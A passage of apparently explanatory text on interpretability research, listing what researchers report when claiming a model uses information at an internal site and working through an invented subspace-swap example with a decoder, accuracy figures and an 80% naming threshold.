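- The effect of damaging the site, if the claim is that the model needs it.
- The pass mark, the reason for it, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.
- A confidence interval, the number of sites searched, and whether anyone monitored the results before deciding to stop.
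- The groups of problems with the lowest scores, and some examples of failures.
- Results with other wordings, other ways of corrupting the input and other training runs.
- The assumptions that the tests didn't check, including any part of the model that the account treats as irrelevant.
- The code and data needed to recalculate the scores.

In an invented example based on Alice's problem, researchers test 1,000 new pairs on which the account predicts a changed answer. The decoder reads the source's number of red balls on 80% of them. Swapping the decoded subspace changes the answer as predicted on 60% (95% interval 57% to 63%), and both happen on 55%. Swapping the random subspace changes the answer as predicted on 2%, and swapping the whole state does so on 90%. When the decoder shows the right number, swapping the decoded subspace changes the answer as predicted about 69% of the time (55/80).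 This would be good evidence that the model uses the number at that site, but it would fall short of the 80% that Ding and colleagues require before they name a carrier.
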